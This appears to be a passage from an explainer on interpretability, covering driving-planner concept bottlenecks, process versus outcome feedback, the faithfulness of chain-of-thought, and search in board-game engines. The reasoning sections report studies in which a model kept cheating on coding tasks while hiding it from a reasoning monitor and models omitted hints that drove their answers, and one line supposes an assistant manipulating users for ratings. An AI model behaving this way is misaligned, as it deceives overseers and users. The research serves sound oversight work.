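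Tesla scrapped its old code for an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The article quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who said that the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but that writing down human values had proved very difficult. Tesla's network can still output objects, road boundaries and traffic lights. According to a second-hand summary of a 2025 talk, posted by Sawyer Merritt, these outputs help engineers with debugging and safety but don't drive the car. If that is accurate, they are like the results of a probe, and a list of objects could be correct even if the driving decision didn't use it.

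Understanding AI suspects that the companies exaggerate their differences. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Wayve promotes a single network for the whole driving task, but its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system." Understanding AI found no details about what this sub-system does.

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses written language as an intermediate output. The model explains what it is about to do before it plans a path, and part of its training rewards explanations that match the path. Nvidia reported that this consistency improved by 37%. A matching explanation is useful to a passenger, but the path may not depend on it, since the camera images could be causing both.

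#### Making the decision depend on the concepts

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the driving company Motional modified a planner that scores possible paths by how human they look. They replaced its last layer with a classifier for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and a new layer that scores paths using only those concepts. They trained these two layers together and left the rest of the network unchanged.

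Driving performance changed by less than 1%. The concept predictions were much less accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.31, and only 23% of positive classifications were correct. So the scores passed to the last layer probably carry a lot of information that the labels don't describe, as in other leaky bottlenecks. The claim that the explanations are "causally faithful" is true in the sense that the planner's decision depends on these scores, but the scores may not represent the concepts the dashboard displays.

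The road tests show why engineers still found the display useful. In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display indicated a stopped vehicle, although there wasn't one. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place and the display gave a similar reading. This rules out the cone as the cause, but showing that the reading caused the stop would require changing the concept's value directly.

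In another test, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, even though the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The planner was ignoring the cyclist and choosing paths that would have caused a collision, but hand-written safety rules stopped the car each time. The outcomes alone would have suggested that the planner could handle cyclists.

In Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) says that regulators' interest in transparency could turn such displays from a research topic into a requirement. If a rule required only a display, developers could easily satisfy it by showing concepts that have little to do with the decision.

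Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, address this gap. They give each concept a list of numbers, whose length indicates whether the concept is present, and train on the effect of each list. Let h be the part of the model that makes the decision, and let Δ_j be the change in its output when only concept j goes from zero to its current value. Their sufficiency loss encourages

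h(0) + Σ Δ_j (over the concepts present) = the expert's action

and another loss encourages the effects of all the concepts to add up to the total. This gives each concept a measurable share of the decision. It also discourages a model from learning that two concepts matter more together, as a wet road and a nearby cyclist might.

Their necessity loss is harder to reconcile with the usual test of whether a model uses a fact. When a concept is absent, the loss replaces its list with one that could plausibly represent the concept as present, and penalises any change in the output. But if a planner uses the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", switching it on should make the car brake. The direction of each list also has no label. In their racing game, the only concepts are "left", "right" and "straight", so the list for "left" must also encode how sharply to turn.

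### Feedback on answers and on reasoning steps

A language model that solves a problem in writing also produces intermediate outputs, and people can give feedback on its final answer or on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter language model on primary-school maths problems.

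For outcome feedback, the researchers showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on those with the right answer. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate human-written solutions. At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. They trained some reward models to predict whether the final answer would be right, and others to predict whether people would judge the steps so far to be right.

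They then measured how often the answer was wrong and, among right answers, how often the solution contained a wrong step:

| Feedback in training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers | Reward model for answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model for answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
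| Written solutions | Reward model for steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Feedback on answers was almost as good for getting answers right, and it needed only one to four tokens of labels per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But it left many more mistakes in the reasoning. In one solution, the model correctly answered that someone used 12 face masks in two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Training did not penalize this mistake because the feedback covered only the final answer.

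The rates of wrong steps are uncertain because the raters, who checked 200 correct answers for each model, often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one did. The differences are larger and more consistent when reward models are used.

The reward model trained on whether final answers were correct agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer. Training the language model to score well on this reward model, instead of directly on right answers, reduced wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. So training a part on outcome labels can teach it to judge the steps, if that is the easiest way to predict the outcome.

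They warn that this may be special to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad steps can improve the result. An assistant trained for high satisfaction ratings might learn to manipulate its users into giving them. Giving feedback on each action, without regard to later ratings, reduces the incentive to do this.

#### What the written steps leave out

A model may also write correct steps that it didn't use to reach its answer. Uesato and colleagues note that most of the computation happens in the network's activations, which the text may not describe. Since 2025, researchers have measured this mismatch in models that learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct answers.

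DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. A reward for staying in one language reduced the mixing but slightly lowered performance. Readable text can still omit the real reason for an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. With more training on outcomes, the rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

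Feedback on the reasoning can make this worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Because the penalty applied to the text, the model could avoid it by changing the text. Judging reasoning steps by how they look is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the answer depends on them.

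*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, found that training on outcomes at the scale of that time hadn't much reduced how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the written reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was also easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasoned briefly, although it needed more computing power.

### Search in place of a larger model

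That last result resembles a suggestion from the commenter who distinguished end-to-end training, local training and human engineering. He proposed also asking whether a system has a separate world model, inference method and planner. He argued that if most of the computation goes into inference and planning, the learned model can be much smaller than a network of equal ability and contain simpler concepts.

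Board games offer a way to test the part about size. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation could reduce the search needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15. A network with a hundredth of the training would therefore need about 15² = 225 times as much search. Training computation isn't the same as size, since it also depends on how long training lasts, but a less trained network can make up for it by searching more.

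Jones was surprised that the exchange was so even, because search seems to take much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

Chess gives a more direct comparison of size. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how good the chess engine Stockfish would judge each move to be. It then played the best-looking move without searching. AlphaZero's network has only 27.6 million parameters. The researchers played the programs against each other and computed Elo ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64%:

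| Player | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's judgments | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | – | 2711 |

(The ratings without search for AlphaZero and Leela use the network that judges positions.)

With search, AlphaZero was 171 Elo points ahead of a network ten times its size, equivalent to scoring about 73% against it. Without search, it was 307 points behind. This supports the claim about size, although the two networks learned from different data by different methods.

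There is less evidence about simpler concepts. The best comes from half-finished queen exchanges. Stockfish's old formula didn't have to account for these because its search handled them, but AlphaZero's network still had to account for them to some extent. So the right kind of search can let a model use simpler quantities. But developers in a competition have no reason to keep the model small, because a better evaluation also makes the search better. Stockfish's developers replaced the formula with a network for this reason. *Chessformer* (2026) reports the same effect for Leela, where a new network with 191 million parameters plays well without search and also made the full engine strong enough to win elite tournaments that included Stockfish.

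A separately trained model can also mislead its planner. A planner looks for the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to find plans that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1. The predicted result of the best-looking plan will be about 2.5 too high. Engineers can reduce the problem without joint training by trying out the chosen plans and adding the real results to the model's training data. The model still learns to predict what happens. A hand-written model with the exact rules of a game doesn't have this problem.

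Search is slow, which creates pressure to distil it by training a network to give the search's result directly. The commenter expected this to recover only some of the lost speed and to bring back some of the safety problems. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer is an example. Its training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computation, yet the transformer finished 412 points below the Stockfish that produced the data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is still out of reach. In Jones's terms, the network has to compress the results of billions of searches into one calculation of fixed length, while Stockfish can start a new search for the position on the board.

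Distillation also removes a readable explanation of each judgment. Stockfish can print the sequence of moves its judgment is based on, and a player can follow it on a board to look for mistakes. The transformer learned only from the final judgments and outputs no such sequence. It might compute something similar internally, as the Sokoban network does with its plans, but researchers would have to find it with probes and interventions.
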